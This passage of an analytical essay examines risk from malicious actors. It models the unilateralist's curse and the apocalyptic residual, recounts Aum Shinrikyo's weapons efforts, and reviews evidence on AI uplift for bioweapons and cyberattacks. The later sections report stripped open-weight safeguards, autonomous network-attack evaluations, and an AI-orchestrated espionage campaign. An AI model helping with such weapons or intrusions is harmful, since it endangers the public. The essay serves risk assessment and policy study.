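People who mean well can also cause harm of this kind. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider situations in which any member of a group can do something that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, without the others' consent. Each member cares only about the common good and acts only if they judge the action beneficial. Since judgments err in both directions, whether someone acts depends on the most optimistic member. They call this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value.

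In their model, an action has a true value V, which is negative if it would do harm. Each of N people estimates V with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, each person wrongly approves a harmful action with probability p = 1 − F(−V), and at least one of N people does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. This has the same form as the incident calculation, with mistakes in place of malice, but p can be much larger. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single judge approves the action 16 percent of the time. The chance that someone acts is about 50 percent with four judges and 58 percent with five. In one of their hypothetical cases, any of the twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by spraying sulfate aerosols, and one does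 so although the other nineteen decide against it. With twenty judges and the same errors as above, the chance that someone acts would be 97 percent.

Their paper gives the historical example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many others could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. In biology, the action in dispute is often publication. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), Esvelt discusses scientists who had assembled the horsepox virus from scratch. He calls the synthesis harmless and grants that its benefits may have justified the disclosure, but he considers it hazardous to publicize widely how a laboratory can readily assemble a poxvirus. Such a disclosure could increase the number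 of people able to act, which is the first factor in the incident formula, so a well-meaning scientist can give a malicious stranger the means to cause harm.

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less ready to act alone than their own judgment suggests. They could pool their information, or defer to a law or a majority vote. Even letting the tallest member decide would remove the bias toward action. Someone who can't consult the others can consider what being the only one in favor would imply, and require a higher estimate before acting. In their example, each of four people should act only if the estimated value is one standard deviation above zero. The curse also applies in reverse when any one member can block something beneficial, as with a veto in the UN Security Council, so the principle doesn't always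 favor inaction.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge a serious objection to their principle. Much of what we now regard as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries would have voted against them. Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers, the secret American documents about the Vietnam War, presumably opposed leaking them, so Daniel Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had deferred to the majority. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its case on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that scholars of earlier ages were often too deferential, so the curse may have corrected an opposite bias that has since weakened, at least in science. The historical objection seems strong for ordinary disputes, in which the gains from many good decisions can outweigh the losses from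 some bad ones. It is much weaker for an action that could kill a billion people, because no number of successful dissidents would make up for that. The principle is also unlikely to restrain the apocalyptic residual, since it appeals only to people who want to do good.

### How long a civilization would last

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), published in the *International Journal of Astrobiology* in 2019, John Sotos asked how long a civilization can survive once many of its members are able to end it. This lifetime is L in the Drake equation, a formula for the number of civilizations in the galaxy whose signals we might detect. His model uses E, the number of people or groups who could end civilization, and P, the chance that each of them does so in a given year. The probability of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(Ey), which gives a median lifetime of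 about 0.7/(EP) years.

If 10,000 people can destroy civilization and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of doing so in a given year, civilization has a 1 percent chance of ending within about ten years. If a million people can do it and each has a 1 in a billion chance, civilization's median lifetime is about 700 years. The risk is the same in both cases because EP, the number of people with access times each person's annual chance of acting, is 0.001. A hundredfold increase in access doesn't raise the risk if each person becomes a hundred times less likely to act, but nothing guarantees that this chance will fall as fast as access grows.

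To gauge how large E might become, Sotos counted people who had published on gene techniques and found about 180,000 with five or more papers. If P is 1 in 10 million, which corresponds to one attempt per million people and a 10 percent success rate, the median lifetime would be about 39 years. If P is 1 in a billion, it would be about 3,900 years. Neither figure is a forecast for us, because the people he counted could end civilization only if someone had found a way to do it with their skills, and P is a guess about how people would act in circumstances that have never arisen.

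Earlier guesses about L had even less to go on. *The Drake Equation at 60*, a 2021 reassessment of the formula, recounts that some early supporters of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence thought as many as 99 percent of civilizations would destroy themselves before making contact. It concludes that the only way to learn L is to find another civilization and ask. Sotos's model doesn't overcome that objection, but it clearly shows how we could estimate survival from access and motive if we knew them.

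### Where the formula goes wrong

To simplify, Sotos explicitly assumes that E and P stay constant, people act independently, no attempt fails, and near misses have no effect. The incident formula allows for failed attempts but otherwise makes the same assumptions.

The most important error can come from uncertainty about whether the technology works in untrained hands. Suppose we think it equally likely that 20 percent of attempts succeed or that none do. The average success rate is still 10 percent, and with 82 million people able to act, the expected number of incidents is still 8.2 a year. But the chance of at least one incident in a year falls from 99.97 percent to about 50 percent, because there is a 50 percent chance that no attempt ever succeeds. A large population averages out differences between people, but not uncertainty about something that affects all of them at once, such as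 how hard the biology is.

Sotos's claim that a spread in the values of P lowers the chance of survival therefore needs a qualification. It is true if some people are more dangerous than others while the average stays the same. If everyone shares the same P and we don't know its value, our uncertainty raises the chance of survival. A known annual risk of 1 percent leaves a 37 percent chance of surviving a century, whereas an even chance that the risk is 0 or 2 percent leaves a 57 percent chance.

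Success rates also change over time. Published methods and better tools raise them, while vaccines and better detection lower them. Artificial intelligence could raise both the success rate and the number of people able to act, for example by coaching users through laboratory work, a danger that GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* examines. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which uses simple multiplicative models of this type, claims confidence only in the direction of a factor's change, not its size. The same limit makes sense for the incident formula.

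Attempts may also come in clusters. With a million people able to act, the illustrative numbers give one attempt a year and a 9.5 percent annual chance of an incident. If the same attempts came in coordinated waves of ten about once a decade, the annual chance would fall to 6.3 percent, but some waves would cause several disasters at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against multiplying the chances of avoiding different catastrophes that may share causes. The warning also applies to attacks that share a cause, such as a group's orders or, in an extreme case, a flaw common to many copies of one AI system. Insurers' models face a related difficulty. *Dark Speculation* (2025) calls the compound Poisson process, in which a random number of events each cause a random loss, "simplistic". Its mathematics is easy when the size of each loss doesn't depend on how many events occur,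 but that independence is unlikely after several attacks, when hospitals are full or people have already fled the cities.

Imitation would raise the rate. Bostrom expects people to be especially likely to choose nuclear destruction once someone has done it and everyone knows it is an option. He doesn't estimate the strength of this effect. If each incident inspires an average of m further incidents, and m is less than 1, imitation multiplies the total by 1/(1 − m). At m = 0.5 the number of incidents doubles, and at m = 0.9 it grows tenfold, which would shorten the 150 years in the example of the million-death bombs to about 15. If m reaches 1, the attacks continue until the world runs out of targets or willing attackers, or until someone stops them. But imitation can't make the first incident more likely, so it matters most when devastation takes many attacks.

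Governments would also react to the first attack. They might seize materials, close laboratories and watch people they had previously ignored, which would reduce the number of people able to attack or their chance of success. Even in the "easy nukes" scenario, Bostrom expects that political will would appear after the loss of a few cities. The formula therefore probably overstates the number of later attacks when society can survive each one and the ingredients can be controlled. If a single release could kill billions, any useful warning would have to come from failed attempts. At a 10 percent success rate, the first attempt would fail nine times out of ten, but the failure would serve as a warning only if someone noticed the attempt and recognized what it was.

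## How many people would do it, and how many could

Bostrom supposes that more than one person in a million is undeterrable, which would mean more than 8,200 people worldwide. He infers this from the variety of human character, arguing that for any action, however self-defeating, some fraction of people would take it. He cites no survey, crime statistic or count of cases. His argument is a good reason to think the share is above zero, but it doesn't show how large the share is. It would also hold if the share were one in a billion, or about eight people.

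Bostrom comes closest to direct evidence in a note on malicious hackers. Some have cut off a city's vital services to extort money, and others seem to act out of ideology or curiosity. He grants that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon. The hackers' behavior supports his list of motives but doesn't show how many people would kill everyone in a city.

The figure also covers a wider group than the name "apocalyptic residual" suggests. Bostrom defines the residual as actors who would destroy civilization, but when he gives the figure, he imagines each member destroying one city. Someone willing to destroy an enemy's capital may not want to end civilization. In the easy nukes scenario, this difference hardly matters, because the bombers would together devastate civilization whether or not any of them wanted to. But a pathogen that kills billions from a single release would attract only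 people who accept, or don't understand, that it could kill their own side too.

### Who would want it

In 2016 the philosopher Émile P. Torres complained that scholars of existential risk had studied dangerous technologies closely but said little about who would use them. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) describes two imaginary worlds. In one, the people are peaceful and nearly all have access to doomsday weapons. In the other, the people are psychopaths and a quarter of them have access to a single such weapon. The second world is more dangerous even though it has fewer weapons.

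Torres thinks that most terrorists would not deliberately cause an existential catastrophe because their goals require people to survive. The Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity, and the Islamic State could not rule the Middle East after destroying it. Torres lists as exceptions believers who think the world must be destroyed to be saved, ecoterrorists who see human extinction as the only way to save the biosphere, and people such as school shooters who want to kill as many others as possible before they die. Torres also includes negative utilitarians, who hold that the aim of morality is to minimize suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this view seems to recommend painlessly ending humanity, though Torres names no negative utilitarian who has tried to do so.

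A later paper by Torres (2023), *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, separates such people's aims from their motives. Their aims might be to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilization, set off an apocalyptic war, or cause extinction. In two 2018 studies, Torres tried to catalogue everyone who might destroy the world on purpose or by accident, according to the forum post *Who shapes global risk*. Such a catalogue shows that the motives exist but not how common they are.

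Torres's reassurance about ordinary terrorists applies much less to the loss of a city than to extinction. The Irish Republican Army's goals required Ireland to survive, but that alone would not have stopped a member from destroying a foreign capital. The count for easy nukes should therefore include political extremists, even if they are excluded from the count for a weapon that would kill everyone.

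An optimist can reply that governments can bargain with political extremists. Extremists use violence as a means to something else, so a compromise that partly gives them what they want may be enough to stop it. Compromise won't stop people who want destruction for its own sake, but there are far fewer of them, and a smaller group is likely to have fewer contacts and less competence. The optimist can add that causing a catastrophe already looks feasible and some people want one, yet none has happened. Either it is harder than it looks, or the people who want it are less able than we imagine, or the authorities are better at stopping them than we realize.

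The point about bargaining is weaker than it seems when destruction is easy. A government can negotiate with an organization whose leaders can call off its members, but not with every sympathizer who has a bomb, and a concession to one would encourage others. The claim about competence has better support, though it rests on a small number of cases.

### The people who have tried

Aum Shinrikyo came closest to the combination that Bostrom fears. Most of what outsiders know about its weapons comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), the product of a multi-year project that included interviews with sect members, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the project, summarizes and assesses its findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

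Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 the sect had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Asahara at first predicted an apocalypse that his followers could avert, then one that only they would survive, and finally one that they should hasten. He seems to have made this last change after the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the sect spent millions of dollars and won very few votes. By then its members had killed a follower who wanted to leave, as well as a lawyer, his wife and their baby son. Each crime made the next one easier to commit and made it harder for those involved to leave.

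In 1990 the sect produced huge amounts of a liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin. Members sprayed it from trucks near the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases. As far as anyone knows, nobody fell ill, not even a member who reportedly slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned. In 1993 the sect sprayed what it hoped was anthrax from the roof of one of its buildings in a residential neighborhood. Neighbors complained about the smell and police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the sect attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995.

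Bleek thinks that in both cases the sect most likely never had a dangerous organism, and he expects it would have failed at later steps even if it had. The head of the biological program had done doctoral studies in virology but lacked practical experience with bacteria. Asahara concluded from the failures that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

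The sect had more success with chemical weapons. On March 20, 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, reports 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Richard Danzig, the former US Navy secretary who led the research, explains the difference. Someone with the right training can follow a recipe in chemistry, he says, but "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab."

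According to Bleek, there is only one other known non-state attempt to make and spread a biological weapon of this kind. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to American news organizations and to Congress, and five people died. The sender seems to have been Bruce Ivins, a biodefense researcher who had the skill that Aum lacked. Whatever his motive, mailing letters to a few addresses looks very different from trying to kill a city's population.

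Al-Qaeda is better evidence about motives than about abilities. Bostrom thinks it would probably have used the nuclear and biological weapons it sought, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 make that easy to believe. But no non-state group is known to have possessed a nuclear weapon, and Bleek's count of groups that released a biological weapon does not include al-Qaeda.

These cases can't show whether one in a million is right. About a dozen members of Aum's inner circle personally carried out its crimes, or roughly one in ten million people in Japan at the time. That rate is too high for a typical country, because we chose Japan for having such a sect. It could also be too low as a measure of willingness, because it leaves out people who would have taken part if they had known how.

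The absence of attacks by specialists is not decisive either. Among 30,000 people with the relevant skills, we should expect to find nobody willing to attack whether the rate is one in a million or one in a billion. The lack of attacks is evidence against much higher rates, however. If one specialist in a thousand were willing, there would be 30 of them at any time, and we would probably know of an attack by now.

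### Why skill has been scarce

Several prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years, but those deadlines passed long ago. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, Adalja (2015) writes that when he lectures on how accessible biological weapons have become, someone almost always asks why there hasn't been a large attack, and he usually finds his own answer unsatisfactory.

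He was reviewing a book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose work offers an answer. Her earlier article, *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), draws on studies of past programs, including the American and Soviet ones, to argue that collecting the right information and expertise does not guarantee success. Much of what people in a working laboratory know is tacit, meaning that they learn it through practice and from colleagues rather than from documents. Whether a program can use that knowledge also depends on how well its managers run it. Her book, *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), draws on archival records and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. It concludes that developing bioweapons is slow and expensive and rarely achieves the expected results, however much a program spends.

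Eukaryote Writes Blog's *The Germy Paradox* (2019) treats this argument as a very good but incomplete explanation for why biological warfare seems to have had no close calls. Nuclear weapons have had many. The difference makes sense if competence is the obstacle in biology, because a program that can't make its weapon work never reaches the point where only luck prevents a disaster.

Bleek and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explain Aum's failure differently. Bleek blames the sect's bungling about as much as the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group may be less inept. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that poor organization is one of the main obstacles, the bungling was less of an accident, because a secretive sect that obeys one man's whims is a bad place for patient laboratory work. In 1990, for example, police arrested three of Aum's leaders for fraud in a land purchase, and the sect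 mistook this for the start of a raid and dismantled its own weapons facilities.

Her explanation seems more convincing for groups like Aum, but it doesn't answer Bleek's other warning. The sect failed for years without giving up, and when one kind of weapon didn't work, it switched to another.

### Motive without skill

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei accepts that the need for skill has protected us but argues that this protection is about to end. Amodei heads Anthropic, an AI company that sells the kind of system he is worried about. He thinks ability and motive may be negatively correlated, because someone capable of releasing a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Exceptions such as Ivins and Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who sent bombs by mail and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years,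 are famous because they are so unusual. An AI system that could coach anyone through the work would give a disturbed loner the abilities of a virologist.

How reassuring the past is depends heavily on the correlation between skill and willingness. Suppose again that one person in a million is willing and that 30,000 people have the skill. If skill and willingness are independent, the expected number of people with both is 0.03. If skilled people are ten times less likely to be willing, it is 0.003. If everyone acquires the skill, the number rises to about 8,200 in either case, which is a 270,000-fold increase from the first figure and a 2.7 million-fold increase from the second. The more the separation of motive and skill has protected us, the less our past safety is evidence about a world in which the skill is easy to acquire. How much of the skill today's AI systems provide has to be measured.

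Evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated seems to contradict Amodei's claim that ability and the desire to attack are negatively correlated. He answers that if a successful attack takes great ability, the people who succeed will be capable, even if most people who want to attack are not. That is a fair point about attacks like Aum's, but it doesn't explain why educated terrorists also carry out shootings and bombings that need little skill. The negative correlation is therefore less certain than he suggests. His main argument doesn't depend on it, though, because the number of people with both traits still rises 270,000-fold if the traits are independent.

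Amodei thinks the best objection is one he has rarely seen raised, that violent people may not want this kind of weapon. A pathogen might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and lacks the appeal of a military fantasy. The work could take months, and most disturbed people may not have the patience. He also observes that mass murder follows fashions. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings in the decades after, and no change in technology explains the shift.

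He calls this "very flimsy protection". Motives change, ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers will prepare for a long time, and the wrong combination has to occur only once. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk across millions of people over a few years. Aum's history supports his point about patience, since the sect worked on its biological program on and off for about three years. Fashion may explain both why nobody attacks for a long time and why one notorious attack could lead to many others.

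### Would fewer malicious people help?

If the residual is so dangerous, reducing it looks like an obvious remedy. Yet halving it would avert only 5 to 10 percent of Type-1 disasters, on Bostrom's assumption that the number of attackers needed is equally likely to fall in any power of ten. The same reasoning shows what larger cuts would achieve. Let R be the number of people both willing and able to attack. If a Type-1 vulnerability exists, the number needed lies somewhere between 1 and R. Dividing the residual by k then prevents devastation only if that number is above R/k, and the probability of that is

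(log₁₀ R − log₁₀ (R/k)) / log₁₀ R = log₁₀ k / log₁₀ R

If we use Bostrom's figure of one in a million and assume that anyone can use the technology, R is about 8,200 and its logarithm is about 3.9. Cuts of different sizes give the following results.

| Cut in the residual | People left | Disasters averted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,100 | 8% |
| 90% | 820 | 26% |
| 99% | 82 | 51% |
| 99.9% | 8 | 77% |

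Even a program that reformed 99 of every 100 would-be destroyers would avert only about half the disasters, and nobody knows how to run such a program. If one attacker is enough to cause a disaster, the program would have to reform all of them to prevent every disaster.

R depends equally on how many people are willing to misuse a technology and how many are able to, so halving the number who are able would help as little as halving the number who are willing. But access can vary far more than motives can. Limiting access from all of humanity to 30,000 specialists cuts R by a factor of 270,000, and no moral or educational campaign could do anything comparable.

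The result depends on Bostrom's assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely, which is only a way of expressing ignorance. If there were good reason to think that devastation would take about 5,000 attackers and that 8,200 people were willing and able, halving the residual to 4,100 would be extremely valuable. The formula also ignores time. Halving the number of willing people halves the rate of attacks, which doubles the expected wait for the first one. That gains almost nothing if attacks come every six weeks, but if they come once in fifty years, it could allow enough time for a defense to be developed.

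Bostrom suggests that making a great many people slightly kinder could help indirectly, because societies might then cooperate better and find it easier to agree on other protections. Torres mentions proposals for "moral bioenhancement", which would use drugs or genetic engineering to increase empathy and the sense of fairness, but notes that better morals would not prevent accidents. Suppose that 500 people each have a button that destroys the world, and each has a 1 percent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. The chance that someone presses it within a decade is about 99 percent.

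Examining people's motives is most useful when few have access, since an employer or a government can then examine each person. In the United States, laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens must assess the suitability of staff who will have access to them, and federal agencies also vet those staff. Bostrom notes that such controls have become more important since the anthrax letters, but he points out gaps in the rules. No body coordinates them worldwide, so someone who expects to fail a check in one country can look for a laboratory in another. The checks also mainly control access to samples of microorganisms, while the greater danger increasingly lies in information, which a person can obtain without applying for a job in a laboratory.

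## How AI lowers the skill and cost of doing harm

Someone who wants that information can now ask an AI model, which can also explain it, adapt it to their case and suggest what to do when a step fails. Researchers call the increase in a person's ability to do a harmful task from using AI "uplift". AI can raise access and success rates in the incident formula, and it can also make each attempt cheaper, so that the same person tries more often. How large these changes are depends on who can get a capable model and how much it helps them.

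### From a few laboratories to many users

Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so most dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in their hands. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the capabilities don't stay there. They write the performance of a model as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a developer spends on computation, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve the first conversion and better algorithms improve the second. Between 2006 and 2021, the operations that a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, the computation needed to reach a fixed accuracy in recognizing images halved every nine months.

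Together these trends would halve the cost of a given result about every six and a half months, making it about 160 times cheaper after four years. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy fell somewhat more than that, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The evidence for language models is thinner. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and in 2022 one company claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

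Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of better chips and algorithms. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance over time, whether the spender is a hobbyist or a company with a hundred million dollars. In their illustration, a large developer reaches a capability first, a mid-sized firm follows, and eventually an individual can afford it, but by then the large developer is far ahead.

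The access effect could open a Type-1 vulnerability because it increases the number of people able to act. The performance effect gives the leaders a chance to prepare, for example by using their stronger models to find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. But Pilz and colleagues warn that in some fields, including biotechnology, attack may be so much easier than defense that a better model offers little protection against a worse one. A lead also loses its value if causing harm takes only a fixed amount of skill. If a weaker model gives enough help to make a pathogen, people can use it to do so even if some company has a model ten times better.

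Most people don't train the powerful models they use, but reach them through a service that the developer runs. The developer can then watch for misuse, refuse requests and ban users. It loses these controls once it publishes a model's trained parameters, because anyone with the hardware can then download and run the model, which is called an open-weight model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Users can strip out the safeguards, pass on copies and run them where nobody can monitor them. When AISI tested two open-weight models, their safeguards were barely an obstacle. Hardware doesn't remain much of an obstacle for long either. The research organization Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards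 match the best performance of a year earlier or less, as its *Open-weight models* summarizes.

Epoch AI calculated in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, whose parameters are private, by an average of four months since January 2026 on a general index of capability. For cyberattack skills, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in July, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI measured the lag in cyberattack skills at six to seven months in October.

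A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models shortly before its open-weight release. CAISI reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI also cautions that past lags don't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jump in cyber skills that two closed models made in April 2026.

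### Novices at the laboratory bench

Until recently there was little evidence on how much access to an AI model helps people do harm. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, had reported a controlled trial by July 2025. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons, either with its model or with the internet alone. The trial tested planning, but most of the difficulty Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes comes later, when people have to make something work in a laboratory.

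Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that stage directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The participants spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory attempting five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose a harmless virus, gave no instructions beyond the goals, and left people to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They randomly assigned 76 participants to work with the internet alone. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

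Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. A larger share of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 against 55.3 percent), though the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7 against 62.5 percent) and statistically significant. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps in the work.

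So few people finished that the main comparison is uninformative by itself. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial, and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74, at which AI would be a hindrance, to 2.62. They had planned for a much bigger difference, with success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. The experts and forecasters they surveyed predicted 12 and 27 percent. At 27 percent, about 21 people in the AI group would have succeeded, but only four did. The trial could still easily have missed a smaller effect, because it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

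Both 1.4 and the top of its interval are small next to the 2,700-fold increase in the incident formula that came from replacing 30,000 specialists with 82 million ordinary people. Amodei fears that AI will give novices the abilities of a virologist, but the models of mid-2025 had not done so.

In the internet group, 5 of 76 beginners completed the core tasks without any help from AI. This doesn't mean that one beginner in fifteen could make a biological weapon, because the trial supplied the building, equipment and materials, simplified some of the work, and let people do each task separately without joining the steps into one process. Aum Shinrikyo had to arrange all of this itself, in secret.

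Several observations from the trial suggest why AI helped so little. When participants asked about assembling DNA, the models often gave them incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which fits the view that people learn manual skills by watching. By that reasoning, growing cells should also have been hard, but beginners in both groups did it much better than the researchers had expected. Participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells than those who used them less. Hong and colleagues warn that both models and users are improving, and that the trial's result should not be treated as a worst case.

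### Help for people who already have skills

Anthropic's tests of newer models, which mostly involved people with scientific training, are less reassuring. In June 2026 the company published a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general release, and only vetted users can get Mythos 5's full abilities in biology.

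Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It meets CB-2 if it can replace the few experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it says this is hard to establish with full confidence. It concludes that the model falls short of CB-2, but calls this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for its earlier models.

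The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a crop-protection exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease, each spent 16 hours designing a defense against a hypothetical engineered plant disease with help from an expert in using language models. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but nobody did the work unaided. Anthropic infers that the model may have cancelled out the specialists' advantage. This may be right, but all six teams used the model, so the exercise didn't measure the specialists' advantage without it.

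The trials that dealt with weapons were small too. In one, five teams of three people planned a catastrophic biological attack on paper. They reported moderate to high uplift for most steps, and the least for acquiring and producing the agent, which depend most on materials and manual skill. Experts found critical gaps in all five plans. In another, seven chemists with doctorates who used the model did significantly better than three who had only the internet, a very small comparison group. Testers also found that the model made arithmetic mistakes, proposed overoptimistic plans and rarely had an original idea. Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether any of the biological designs would work.

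The chemistry tests also showed that the model gave the most help to people with the most expertise. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because an expert can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, whereas a beginner may not notice that anything is wrong. This would explain why models score well on examinations yet helped beginners little. On a virology test that includes images, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts. Hong and colleagues had picked their models partly for high scores on the same test.

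If this is right, AI currently helps a group like Aum Shinrikyo more than it helps a lone amateur. A model that makes a generalist perform like a specialist could have given the head of the sect's biological program much of the textbook knowledge about bacteria that he lacked, though probably not the laboratory skill. It also would not have fixed the sect's poor management.

Anthropic is more worried about states. It thinks a highly capable, determined state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model's parameters. Because of concerns about sophisticated actors, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

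In September 2026, Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about the next version, Mythos 5.1, again with "some uncertainty" about CB-2. Reviewing that decision, MCNAIR noted that, as far as its reviewers knew, the company had introduced its latest automated CB-2 test in May, with an earlier model. Anthropic is also testing its own product. It has a commercial reason to play down the danger, since blocking biology queries turns away customers, but it may also gain from a reputation for taking danger seriously. Larger trials by outsiders would be more convincing than either of Anthropic's judgments.

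### Attacks on computer networks

Computer attacks need no manual skill, so a model that knows how to carry out a step can often do it without a person. To measure this, AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker who is already inside must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

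The results improved within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed a second simulation, involving industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved that one before. AISI also estimates the longest task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that the best models can complete at least 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models it tested were well ahead of that trend.

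These simulated networks are easier targets than a well-run company's network because no defenders respond to the attack and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can independently attack at least small, poorly defended networks once given access, but AISI can't say whether the model could break into well-defended ones.

Even a modest success rate matters when trying again costs little. If each attempt has a 3 in 10 chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 97 percent. At advertised prices, a full-length run in AISI's simulation cost about $85 with two closed Anthropic models that preceded Mythos Preview, and an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, which stalled about a third of the way through. A real network's defenders would probably notice some of the failed attempts and close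 the gap. But an attacker on a computer can start again at once, whereas a beginner in the biology trial could spend days on a single failure.

The best-known real case involved a skilled group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Only some of the intrusions succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). The law firm Paul, Weiss, in a summary of Anthropic's report for its clients, wrote that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation by itself.

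If people had to do only 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. This would greatly help an organization that already knows what it wants to steal and how to use it. It is not evidence that a beginner could have done the same, and the 10 to 20 percent figure comes from the company whose product did the rest of the work.

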